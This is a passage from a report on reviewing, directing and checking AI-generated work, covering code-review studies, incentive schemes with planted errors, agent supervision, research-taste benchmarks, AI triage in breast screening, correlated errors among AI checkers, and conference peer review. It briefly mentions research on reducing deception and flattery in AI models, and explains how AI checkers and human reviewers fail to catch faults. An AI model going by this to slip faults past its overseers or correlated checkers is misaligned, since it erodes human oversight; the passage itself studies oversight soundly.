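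The studies may disagree about comments because they compare different things. Chen and Stratton compare firms before and after they adopted agents, while Yu and colleagues compare a reviewer's earlier reviews of agents' work with later ones. Suppose reviewers at a firm write an average of one comment per change before the firm adopts agents, 1.6 just afterwards, and 1.4 once they are used to agents. The first comparison would correctly show a rise of at least 40%, and the second a fall of about 12%.

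The reviewers also differ. Many on public projects are volunteers, whereas engineers at a firm have paid time for review and an employer who will ask about an outage. The GitHub data end in July 2025, while the firms' data run to August 2026, when agents were doing more of the work. A firm's average can also rise because a few senior engineers write many more comments while their colleagues approve without commenting.

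At the company that He and colleagues studied, human comments became rarer as the number of changes grew. Yet when the researchers compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than the others and took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion. Reviewers seem to have looked harder at AI-written changes than at others, but they commented on a shrinking share of a much larger total.

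AI reviewers also complicate the count. At that company, bots wrote about half of all comments, and He and colleagues had to exclude the bot comments. A study that counted them would show a rise in comments even if people were writing fewer.

### Finding out whether reviewers are looking

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that mandatory human review of AI-written code "creates the appearance of assurance" and that agents should check it instead. Whether a firm should agree depends on how many errors its reviewers catch, which most firms don't know. They could find out by planting errors in the code under review. Airports already test their screeners this way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage.

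Planted errors may also restore the incentive to look. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that no payment scheme based only on accuracy can sustain a reviewer's effort at a limited cost as AI improves. In their simplest example, effort runs from 0 to 1 and equals the share of AI errors she catches, and it costs her half its square. If the firm pays her R for each correct result, she will choose an effort of

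(1 − p) × R

where p is again the chance that the AI is right. To make her catch 80% of the errors, R has to be 8 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, 80 when it is wrong 1% of the time, and 800 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time. The effort itself costs her only 0.32. Random spot checks do not solve the problem, because a checked item is also very likely to be right whether or not she looked. More complicated schemes can slow the increase in pay but cannot stop it.

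Now suppose the firm plants an error in one item out of 20 and pays a bonus for each one she catches. Her effort is then the bonus divided by 20, so a bonus of 16 makes her catch 80% of errors no matter how good the AI is. The firm pays an average of 0.64 per item.

Yin and colleagues tested their scheme only in simulations. The scheme assumes that reviewers work out what effort will earn them and cannot tell a planted error from a real one. They suggest reusing past AI mistakes that people corrected, which would at least look genuine. Planting errors also takes work. Estimating a detection rate of around 60% to within ten percentage points takes about 90 planted errors, or 1,800 reviewed items if one in 20 contains a planted error. Somebody also has to remove every planted error the reviewer misses before a customer finds it.

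Paying reviewers to be accurate helps only if they can tell when the AI is wrong, and experiments that tried it have had mixed results. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) traces over-reliance on AI largely to incentives that do not reward checking, but also found that bonuses could make people rely less on AI that was better than they were. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus raised raters' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on examples the AI got wrong, but it did not raise their overall accuracy or appear to reduce over-reliance.

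Asking people to judge before they see the AI's answer deals with anchoring more directly. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this along with other designs that make people stop and think, such as a delay before the answer appears. Together these designs reduced over-reliance more than explaining the AI's advice did, though people liked them least. The method suits quick judgments such as reading a scan. For longer work it can take more time than the AI saves, because doing a task usually takes much longer than reviewing a draft of it. A quicker version would have the reviewer write down what a good answer must contain before opening the draft.

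Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that nobody sees too many of an agent's changes, and taking a second look when someone has approved a long run of them. They did not test either measure. Rotation might help if the cause is habit, but it leaves the incentives unchanged, because errors would still be rare and the reward for checking would still be small. It also brings in people who know the code less well. Taking a second look at long runs takes less effort and would show whether those approvals were careless or deserved.

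Whether it helps to review fewer items more deeply depends on how people find errors. Suppose the online shop's engineer has eight hours to review the day's forty changes, eight of which are faulty. Her chance of finding a fault follows Lijo's curve, with an average search time of 20 minutes. If she gives every change 12 minutes, she finds about 3.6 of the eight faults. If she picks ten changes at random and gives each 48 minutes, she finds about 1.8, because most of the faults are in changes she never opens.

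But the result reverses if she needs ten minutes to understand each change before she can find anything wrong with it. She then finds fewer than one fault by skimming all forty, but still finds about 1.7 by studying ten. Deeper checks therefore help more with unfamiliar or complicated work than with short, routine items. They also work much better if she can tell which ten changes are the riskiest.

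## What changes when people direct instead of review

People can prevent some faults by giving better direction, and a firm can safely read fewer outputs if fewer of them contain faults. Directing also takes a largely fixed amount of time per project, because one set of instructions can cover many outputs, while reviewing takes more time with every output.

### A hundred product pages

Suppose a furniture shop wants AI agents to build 100 web pages, one for each product. A manager spends 60 minutes directing the work. She decides which facts each page must contain, where the agents should find them and which claims they must avoid. Checking a page takes her 15 minutes. If she checks every page, the project takes 1,560 minutes of her time, or 26 hours. If she checks 5% of the pages, it takes 135 minutes. Her total time is

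D + n × s × r

where D is the time she spends directing, n is the number of outputs, s is the share she checks, and r is the time each check takes.

| Pages | Her time if she checks all | Share of it spent directing | Her time if she checks 5% | Share of it spent directing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 360 minutes | 17% | 75 minutes | 80% |
| 100 | 1,560 minutes | 4% | 135 minutes | 44% |
| 1,000 | 15,060 minutes | 0.4% | 810 minutes | 7% |

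She recovers an extra hour spent on direction if it spares her four checks. Even when she checks only 5% of the pages, review again takes up most of her time at 1,000 pages. But if she only wants to know how often the agents go wrong, she can check a fixed number of pages, because the precision of her estimate depends mainly on how many she checks and very little on their share of the total.

The table doesn't count faults. Suppose five of the 100 pages have one fault each, and she catches 60% of the faults on the pages she checks. Checking everything leaves an average of two faulty pages on the website, and checking 5% leaves 4.85. Checking 5% saves her 1,425 minutes but misses 2.85 more faults, so it is the better choice if each missed fault causes the shop less than about 500 minutes of work.

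Better direction could save her time and keep the accuracy of a full review. If clearer instructions prevented 60% of faults, cutting the number of faulty pages from five to two, checking 5% of pages would leave 1.94 faulty ones. Without the clearer instructions, a full review that catches 60% of faults would leave about as many. On these numbers, she could spend almost 25 hours on her instructions before they took as long as checking every page. It is much harder to estimate how many faults an extra hour on instructions would prevent. In OpenAI's GDPval test, GPT-5 did worse with shortened instructions, so direction matters, but the result does not show when a manager's instructions are good enough.

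Mistakes in direction also spread further. If the manager tells the agents to take each sofa's width from a column that gives the width of its box, every sofa page will be wrong. Checking a small sample is a good way to catch this kind of mistake. If a fault is on all 100 pages and she has a 60% chance of noticing it on each, checking five pages will reveal it 99% of the time. If it is on only two pages, five random checks will reveal it about 6% of the time. But the 99% assumes that each check is independent. If she compares the pages with the same wrong column, she will miss the mistake however many she checks.

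### How many agents one person can run

If the shop had ten projects like this every week, checking every page would take six and a half full-time people. Checking 5% would take one person 22.5 hours. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect firms to organise work as a "sandwich", in which people set the intent, machines do the work and people verify it. Nearly all the shop's staff would be verifying until the manager stopped having every page checked.

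The number of agents one person can keep busy is roughly the time an agent spends on each output divided by the human time each output needs. If an agent takes an hour to build a page, a manager who checks every page can keep about four agents busy, because each page takes 15.6 minutes of her time, including its share of the time she spends giving direction. If she checks 5% of the pages, each takes 1.35 minutes of her time on average, and she can keep about 44 agents busy.

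That second figure falls from 44 to 18 if each page also raises a question that takes her two minutes to answer. Directing takes a fixed amount of time only when one decision settles many cases, as it does for 100 similar pages. A hundred unrelated software features would each need their own instructions. Agents also tend to need help at the same time, so some wait while she deals with others, and she loses time remembering what each one was doing. Most of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said agents had reduced their workload, but many still found supervising them mentally demanding.

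Directing also takes different skills from reviewing. Someone writing instructions, unlike a reviewer with a page in front of her, has to foresee cases that don't exist yet, such as a sofa sold in two widths, and choose which decisions to leave to the agents. Wu and colleagues found that developers stepped in when agents misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they were asked to. Spotting those problems early requires knowing what the work is for, but it may not require being able to do all of it by hand.

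### Evidence on dividing the work

In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI did better together when they divided the labour, such as by handling different subtasks. The benefit appeared whether their joint performance was compared with that of people alone or with the better of the person and the AI. The evidence for the second comparison is weaker, with about a 3% chance of a difference that large if dividing the work had no effect. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments, so one or two such results could be due to chance. They call the findings exploratory and warn that these do not establish causes. Researchers may have divided the work mainly in tasks that split naturally, where collaboration would have gone well anyway. Dividing subtasks also differs from directing, since a person might take the easier half and leave the planning to the AI.

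In *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, Zenan Chen and Jason Chan (2024) compared two ways of using a language model to write advertisements. Some participants used it as a "ghostwriter", which did most of the writing. Others used it as a "sounding board", which commented on what they had written. Chen and Chan then ran the advertisements on social media and counted clicks. The sounding board improved the advertisements of people without professional experience. The ghostwriter gave no significant benefit and made experts' advertisements worse, apparently because the experts anchored on its draft.

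That is a point against having skilled people edit AI drafts, at least with the models of the time. Models write better now, so experts may have less to lose. Using AI as a sounding board also saves much less labour, because the person still writes everything, which makes it impractical for 100 product pages. Chen and Chan did not test this, but a manager could ask AI to check her instructions for missing cases before the agents start. She would write one document instead of 100, and the criticism would improve every page.

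*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2025), a later experiment, suggests a drawback to both roles. It gave 1,100 people creative tasks with direct answers from a model, coaching from a model or no help. Help could improve people's performance while they had it but leave them doing worse when they worked alone. If the same happened at work, people who relied on AI for ideas might gradually become worse at directing it.

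Experience seems to help people direct coding agents. *AI Agents, Productivity, and Higher-Order Thinking* (Suproteem Sarkar, 2025) studied users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Companies merged 39% more pull requests after the agent became the default. More experienced developers accepted the agent's work more often and were more likely to plan before asking for code. They may have accepted more because they gave clearer instructions and chose more suitable tasks. But people who check less carefully also accept more, so the acceptance rate alone cannot show that experienced developers directed the agent better.

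Wu and colleagues summarise Anthropic's records of millions of Claude Code sessions, in which experienced users let the agent act without approval more often but also interrupted it more often. If they had stopped paying attention, they would probably have interrupted less. The pattern fits a move from reviewing each proposed action to redirecting the agent when something looks wrong.

However, part of the pattern may be mechanical. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing the next request, but those who have turned off requests have to interrupt it, so the same amount of correction would be recorded as more interruptions. Experienced users may also give agents longer or harder jobs, which create more reasons to step in. Interrupting also helps only with problems that a person sees in time, and an agent can delete a file faster than a person can read the command.

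How much freedom people give an agent depends partly on temperament. Wu and colleagues found that it varied much more between developers than between kinds of work. In an earlier survey they cite, 448 Microsoft developers accepted less autonomy for work they were responsible for and more for demanding work. These preferences often conflict in the jobs where AI could save the most time, because people are often responsible for demanding work.

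### Whether direction stays human

Moving people from review to direction may give them only a temporary role if AI can also decide what to do. Most of the evidence comes from research, where direction includes choosing a question, a method and what to try next.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret results, and tests only the last two. Each of its eight tasks set an AI research problem, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model under test decided what to try and described the experiment, a separate coding agent ran it, and the model used the results to plan the next one. The model could use one specialised chip for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts, who had the same coding agent and limits but could not use AI to design experiments. The best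 expert attempt on each task was the standard for judging the models.

Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard, though with only eight tasks, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.4. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, whereas doubling used to take 14 months. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has improved much more steadily, doubling about every 15 months.

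The experts were still better at telling real improvements from chance. The strongest of them first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation. The experts were no more original than the models, though. An AI labeller found no truly new component in the 540 final model submissions it examined, or in the experts' submissions.

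In four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also tested the models without the scoring rule, so the models had to work out what counted as a good result. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. Neither fall is statistically significant, and the comparison is harsh on the models because the experts had known the rule. If the effect is real, telling Opus 5.0 what counted as good helped about as much as doubling its computing time.

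AI can already do without some human direction once people have defined success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop them. The agents did no better when they started from the researchers' ideas, which suggests that directing their methods added nothing. But people had chosen which behaviours to reduce, and public benchmarks measured the results. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that people can delegate tasks with an easily checked number but still have to decide which numbers are worth improving.

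Two tests of whether AI can choose worthwhile research questions and approaches seem to disagree. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026), 19 models proposed studies of American politics, and graders compared the proposals blind with summaries of highly cited papers by the political economist James Snyder. The graders generally preferred the research designs of models released in 2026 to Snyder's, but thought the models' questions were much less valuable. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals, based on research available in 2025, with papers published by people in the same fields in 2026. These models, by contrast, often identified the fields' problems and methods, but rarely the concrete approaches that researchers went on to use.

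The difference may come from how each test measures quality. *IdeaTaste* rewards proposals for resembling what people did next. This could penalise a good idea that nobody else had, but there was little sign of that, since expert graders gave their lowest ratings to the proposals that no human paper shared. Hall and Myers compared ordinary attempts by models with some of the best-known work of a distinguished scholar, so the models' questions might have done better in a fairer test. Their human graders also did not consistently agree on which questions were valuable. Hall and Myers suggest that people may value a question partly because a person asked it. If so, a better model would not necessarily win more comparisons.

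Choosing between proposals is another part of direction, and AI does it poorly by the available measure. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI-written proposals for safety research experienced researchers had preferred, using 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Nearly all the models scored close enough to 50% that they could have been guessing, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the test cannot rank models reliably.

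The 77% figure also overstates how much the researchers agreed overall. Before they discussed the proposals, their estimated agreement was 53%, barely above chance. It rose to 68% after they had talked in pairs and Baig and colleagues had dropped judgments that the researchers were not confident about. It reached 77% only for pairs of proposals with a large difference in score. Some of the early disagreement came from people misreading a proposal, and some from real doubts about what would work. Nobody carried out the proposed research to see who was right, so the test shows that AI does not yet share researchers' preferences, but not how good those preferences are.

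The strongest case of AI working with almost no direction comes from mathematics. The problem 3-SAT asks whether a set of yes-or-no choices can satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving up to three of the choices. Many computer scientists believed that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with the number of choices. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal version of Claude found the core of a faster method on October 16, 2026, with no human input. Researchers then helped improve the presentation.

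The model therefore solved the problem without a person choosing any of the steps. But computer scientists had long before defined the problem and exactly what would count as solving it, and a computer could check the proof. The furniture shop has no equivalent definition of a good product page.

In another case, a person set the goal and did little else. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about the zeta function. By Anthropic's account, the model's first 650 ideas failed. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 other agents. The attempt produced a new lower bound but did not prove the hypothesis. Sumner's messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going", and Anthropic thinks they helped. Asking for a second attempt was useful direction, but it took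 no mathematical skill and is not hard to automate.

These results come from fields with unusually clear goals or unusually expert judges, so they are a poor basis for predicting how soon AI will direct ordinary office work. Even for AI research, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) gives an early answer of "No". AI seems likely to take over the choice of methods first, especially where it can measure its own progress. People may keep choosing the goals for longer, partly because that choice can depend on ownership rather than skill. The furniture shop's owner decides whether to sell sofas because the shop and the money are hers. She could keep that decision even if a model's advice were better than her own judgment, but it might take her only a few minutes a year.

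### When the goal is wrong or nobody can judge the result

Directing an agent instead of reviewing its work fails if the goal is badly stated. An agent that follows a mistaken instruction perfectly will produce consistently wrong work. Stronger models do not always help. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thinks GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but often misreads what the user wants. He finds it useful mainly when people set up the task so that the model doesn't have to work out what they want. This is one person's opinion, but it is plausible because solving a problem and guessing what somebody meant by it are different abilities.

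Good instructions may still produce work that isn't good enough. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A firm in that position still has to check the work, even after it has learned to write better instructions.

The best reply is that people can do part of the checking in advance by writing acceptance tests. Suppose the manager spends another 60 minutes writing tests, such as one that compares each stated price with the shop's price list. If the tests catch half of the five faults and she still checks 5% of the pages, about 2.4 faults remain and the project takes 195 minutes of her time. Checking every page by hand would leave two faults but take eight times as long.

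But tests have the same weakness as the instructions behind them. If the manager writes a test that compares each sofa's width with the wrong column, every incorrect page will pass. She needs to check the widths against something that doesn't depend on her instructions, such as the manufacturer's data sheet or a tape measure. It also helps if someone else writes the tests, because they may not share her assumptions.

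A few early checks can then improve all the later work. If the manager finds a sofa sold in two widths, she can add a rule for such products and a test for the rule, and both will apply to the remaining pages and to next year's catalogue. Without the check, she might never have thought of the rule. A firm that stops reviewing entirely loses this way of improving its directions, so it may do well at first and then fail when products or customers change.

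Some work is hard to test in advance. A company can require every contract to limit its liability to a certain sum and check each draft for that limit, but no test today will show how a court will read the clause in five years. frmsaul says it is also hard to quantify whether a safety method will keep working on more capable models. In such cases the person has to judge the reasoning, which takes the time and skill that direction was supposed to save.

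People can still limit the harm a bad instruction does. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers called for agents whose actions are limited, easy to observe or easy to reverse. The same reasoning applies outside software. The furniture shop can correct a web page in minutes, so the manager can publish most of the pages after checking a few. Before she has the same text printed in 50,000 catalogues, she has good reason to read every page.

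## Handing the checking to machines

The furniture shop's manager can improve her instructions and read fewer pages, but some faults will remain. Machines can take over some of the checking in four ways. The table applies each to the online shop, where agents open forty pull requests a day and the only engineer can review ten.

| Arrangement | At the online shop | What people still do | How a fault gets through |
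|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical check | A test presses the cancel button twice and counts the refunds | Decide what to test | Nobody wrote a test for it |
| AI reviewer that advises | AI comments on each change | Read every change and decide | AI and the engineer both overlook it |
| AI that sorts | AI rates the risk of each change | Read the ten riskiest | AI rates the change as safe |
| AI that approves alone | AI merges whatever passes its review | Set the standard and deal with failures | AI overlooks it |

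When AI approves changes alone, review takes no human time, and the production model described earlier treats this as full automation. The other arrangements only reduce the human time each change needs, or direct that time to the changes that need it most.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has the most reliable mechanical checks. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI can write proofs that a computer can verify. A small core program accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps under fixed logical rules, regardless of who wrote the proof or how convincing it looks. Once Lean accepts a proof, nobody has to read it to know that the conclusion follows.

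Somebody still has to check that the theorem in Lean is the one people wanted to prove. For example, Lean's main library defines any number divided by zero as zero, so a carelessly worded statement about fractions can be true for reasons unrelated to the original problem. But the statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, so the checker may have to read only a few pages instead of hundreds.

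Lean cannot show whether a theorem is important, and a proof can be correct without anybody understanding it. Partly for that reason, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, introduced experimental rules for 2027. Its program committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers, submissions are public and show the authors' names, and every paper needs a video of an author explaining it. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, compared with about 800 at recent editions.

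These rules make authors do some of the work of showing that a paper deserves attention. But an author could read out an explanation written by AI, so a video is weaker evidence of understanding than live answers to a reviewer's questions.

Most work has no equivalent of Lean. Even a software test is much weaker than a proof, because it checks only particular cases. A test that presses the cancel button twice won't show what happens when a customer cancels at the moment the warehouse sends the parcel.

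### AI reviewers that comment on code

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 public GitHub projects up to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested, compared with 56.5% of those that people suggested. Because the AI reviewers made 88,011 suggestions and people made only 25,673, each group supplied about 14,500 that developers adopted. But the AI reviewers also made roughly 73,000 suggestions that developers didn't adopt, which somebody still had to read or ignore.

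*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found a higher success rate for CodeRabbit, a popular AI reviewer. Developers accepted 36.4% of its comments and rejected 56.3%, and the rest led to discussion. The data end in September 2025 and include only comments that received a reply, about 9% of the total. Developers may have acted on or ignored many of the others without replying.

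The two results are closer than they look, because Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted only if the code came to resemble it. In a sample of suggestions that developers had discussed but not adopted, 24% had led to a different fix and 29% were wrong. If that sample is typical, about 37% of all AI suggestions led to a fix, almost the same as CodeRabbit's acceptance rate.

Companies sometimes report much higher figures because they count something else. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a deployment at the appliance maker Beko in which developers marked 73.8% of automated comments as resolved. Developers can mark a comment as resolved without changing any code, so that figure does not measure how many faults they fixed.

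AI reviewers seem to have taken on much of the search for defects in the projects that Zhong and colleagues studied. Developers adopted about 5,500 defect-related suggestions from AI and only about 330 from people. The true difference is probably smaller, because people often describe a defect without writing the replacement code, and an AI model classified the suggestions. People also used reviews to ask why the author made a choice, discuss testing and pass on knowledge of the project. AI reviewers rarely did any of this, and more than 95% of their comments concerned defects or improvements to the code.

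AI reviewers probably speed up decisions, but there is little evidence that they reduce defects. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, which covers 1.02 million pull requests from 207 projects, links several patterns of AI involvement to faster decisions but not to better reviews. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI largely replaced human comments, and the share of changes that engineers had to undo stayed about the same.

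Jellyfish reports that 18 of its own engineers more than doubled their pull requests after it gave them an AI reviewer, from 11.4 each to 23.9 over two months. But the average pull request shrank from 1,481 lines to 268, so each engineer changed about 60% fewer lines in total. Bug reports fell from 2.7 per engineer to 2.2, or about nine fewer in total, which could easily be chance. In a later comparison, the typical change took 17.8 hours to complete for engineers with the AI reviewer and 5.5 hours for those without. Jellyfish thinks the extra pull requests were competing for human reviewers' attention.

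AI comments may also make developers less likely to merge a change, though the evidence is weak. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) found that developers merged 45% of coding agents' pull requests when only AI had commented and 68% when only people had. The researchers partly blame unhelpful AI comments, but they measured helpfulness only on abandoned changes, so they can't tell whether merged changes received better comments. Another possible reason for the gap is that maintainers don't bother to comment on changes they don't want. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), studies that use the same collection of pull requests have reached opposite conclusions about acceptance and review effort, depending on which agents and projects they included.

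None of the AI reviewers in that comparison could approve a change, so its results apply to AI that advises people, not AI that approves changes on its own. People also have to spend time checking the advice. Developers surveyed for *Level Up!* (2026) mentioned AI comments that were wrong because the reviewer had not considered relevant code elsewhere, and others that were hard to verify.

### Sorting by risk

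Sorting AI output by risk lets a reviewer skip some of it, while advice saves little reading if the reviewer still has to read everything. Suppose AI drafts 1,000 letters for a law firm, and 100 of them contain an error. A lawyer takes 15 minutes to check a letter and catches 60% of the errors in those she reads. A second AI system ranks the letters by risk, and she reads only those above a threshold the firm chooses.

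| Letters she reads | Faulty letters among them | Her time | Faulty letters sent out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 40 | 12.5 hours | 76 |
| Riskiest 20% | 80 | 50 hours | 52 |
| Riskiest 50% | 95 | 125 hours | 43 |
| All | 100 | 250 hours | 40 |

If she lowers the threshold so that she reads 20% of the letters instead of 5%, she spends about an hour and a half for each additional error she catches. Going from 20% to 50% takes more than eight hours per additional error, and going from 50% to all of them takes about 42 hours. If a missed error costs the firm as much as 20 hours' work, she should read only the riskiest half.

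Sorting may also make her more accurate. Errors occur in 40% of the riskiest fifth of letters but only 10% of all letters, and people search more carefully when they often find something. The firm still needs someone to check a random sample of the letters AI rates as safe. Otherwise it won't know how many errors they contain, or notice if the ranking gets worse.

Researchers have tested this kind of sorting on a large scale in breast screening. Some European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, although very few of the women have cancer. In 2021 and 2022, the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either double reading or screening with AI support. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the AI gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read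 those scored 10. The AI also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), the trial's latest publication, reports the interval cancers. These are cancers that screening missed or that were not yet visible at the time, and that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The figures for workload and cancers found come from an expert panel's summary in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

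| | AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | – |

The trial showed that AI support did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, which was its aim. It did not show that the rate fell, because the data are compatible with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared later. Some of the additional cancers may therefore have grown too slowly to cause symptoms within two years. The expert panel thinks finding them was a real benefit, because most were small, invasive cancers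 that had not reached the lymph nodes.

MASAI is good evidence that AI can replace the second reader for most mammograms. At least one radiologist read every examination, so the trial is not evidence for removing the first reader as well. The AI's help with detection may explain more of the additional cancers found than the sorting does.

A higher threshold for human review would remove the first reader from some examinations too. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations. If radiologists had read only those that AI rated as high-risk, they would have done about 70% fewer readings and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. At the rate of five cancers per 1,000 women in MASAI's double-reading group, that is about one missed cancer for every 10,000 readings avoided. The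 study may somewhat understate AI's performance, because counting only the cancers that radiologists found leaves out any that AI caught and they overlooked.

A threshold that works for one version of a system may not suit the next. In one comparison, the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers, while a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Both gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. A hospital that updated its software would therefore need to recheck how many cancers fell below its threshold.

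In November 2026 England launched a larger trial, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, as CNA reported in *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The trial, called EDITH, has begun recruiting, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

Screening programmes can learn from their mistakes because doctors often discover a missed cancer within a few years and record it. The law firm in the example would have more trouble choosing a threshold, because law firms rarely have a record of the errors they missed.

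### When two checkers make the same mistakes

If AI is going to replace a human reviewer, adding a second AI checker seems an obvious precaution. How much it helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 1%. If they fail on exactly the same cases, both will miss 10%, and the second checker adds nothing. In general, the share that both miss is

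m² + r × m × (1 − m)

where m is the share that each one misses and r is the correlation between their misses. With m at 10%, a correlation of 0.3 means that 3.7% of faults get past both, and a correlation of 0.5 means that 5.5% do.

The same problem arises when one AI checks another's work. A checker might catch 90% of the faults in a standard test but far fewer of those made by a closely related model, because whatever misled that model may mislead the checker too.

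*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer. Across more than 350 models, two models that were both wrong agreed about 60% of the time, according to the summary in *Pramana* (2026). A checker may miss a smaller share of errors than this, because it may know the right answer when the first model does not. For example, if a checker answers each question itself and flags any answer that differs from its own, and it is wrong on half of the questions that the first model got wrong, it will miss about 30% of the first model's errors.

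Errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Better models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder for another good model to catch.

Later studies of AI judges, which grade work against a list of requirements, disagree about how serious the problem is. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with AI systems built specifically to make such decisions. The two kinds tended to be wrong in the same places, and using each vendor's more advanced model did not change that. Some of the shared errors may not have been errors, because the human graders who set the standard sometimes disagreed with one another.

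By contrast, *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of three leading models overlapped by an average of only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. If overlap means the share of two models' combined errors that both made, two models that are each wrong in 10% of cases would both be wrong in about 3%, compared with 1% if their errors were independent and 10% if they overlapped completely.

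But part of the low overlap comes from models erring in opposite directions. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 was often too strict, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 were more lenient. A model that rejects good work will share few errors with one that accepts bad work, but adding the strict model also raises more false alarms. A firm worried about missed faults should look only at the bad work that each model accepts.

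Developers have not always tried to make the checker independent. Zhong and colleagues found 928 review conversations in which an AI reviewer commented first on code from an AI agent, and in 94% of them the agent was reviewing its own work. Using a model from another AI company would probably reduce the overlap in errors between the agent and its checker. A test that runs the code would probably reduce it further, unless the agent that wrote the code also wrote the test.

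People are still needed to measure how well an AI judge performs. *Pramana* points out that this requires correct answers for comparison, and if another AI supplies them, somebody has to measure that AI's accuracy too. A firm can do this with a sample.

### AI in scientific peer review

Scientific conferences have a severe shortage of reviewers. ICML, a leading machine learning conference, received 6,538 papers in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment at the 2026 conference that compared the effects of two policies on reviewers' use of language models. One policy banned the models entirely, while the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own writing, but not to judge a paper or draft a review.

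The organisers took the 16,877 papers whose authors had accepted either policy and randomly moved 1,686 of them to the ban on AI. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others, and the average scores were almost identical. Reviews were about 7% longer when the conference allowed AI, and the people supervising the reviewers rated them slightly higher, perhaps partly because they were longer. A second comparison was between reviewers who read the same papers under different, randomly assigned policies. Reviews were again longer when AI was allowed, but there was no difference in rated quality.

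In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the other policy admitted using one in a forbidden way. The experiment therefore measured the effect of a policy and probably understates any effect of AI itself. Allowing limited help barely affected decisions, but the experiment did not test whether AI can judge papers. It also did not measure how long reviewers took, although those who used AI generally said it saved them time.

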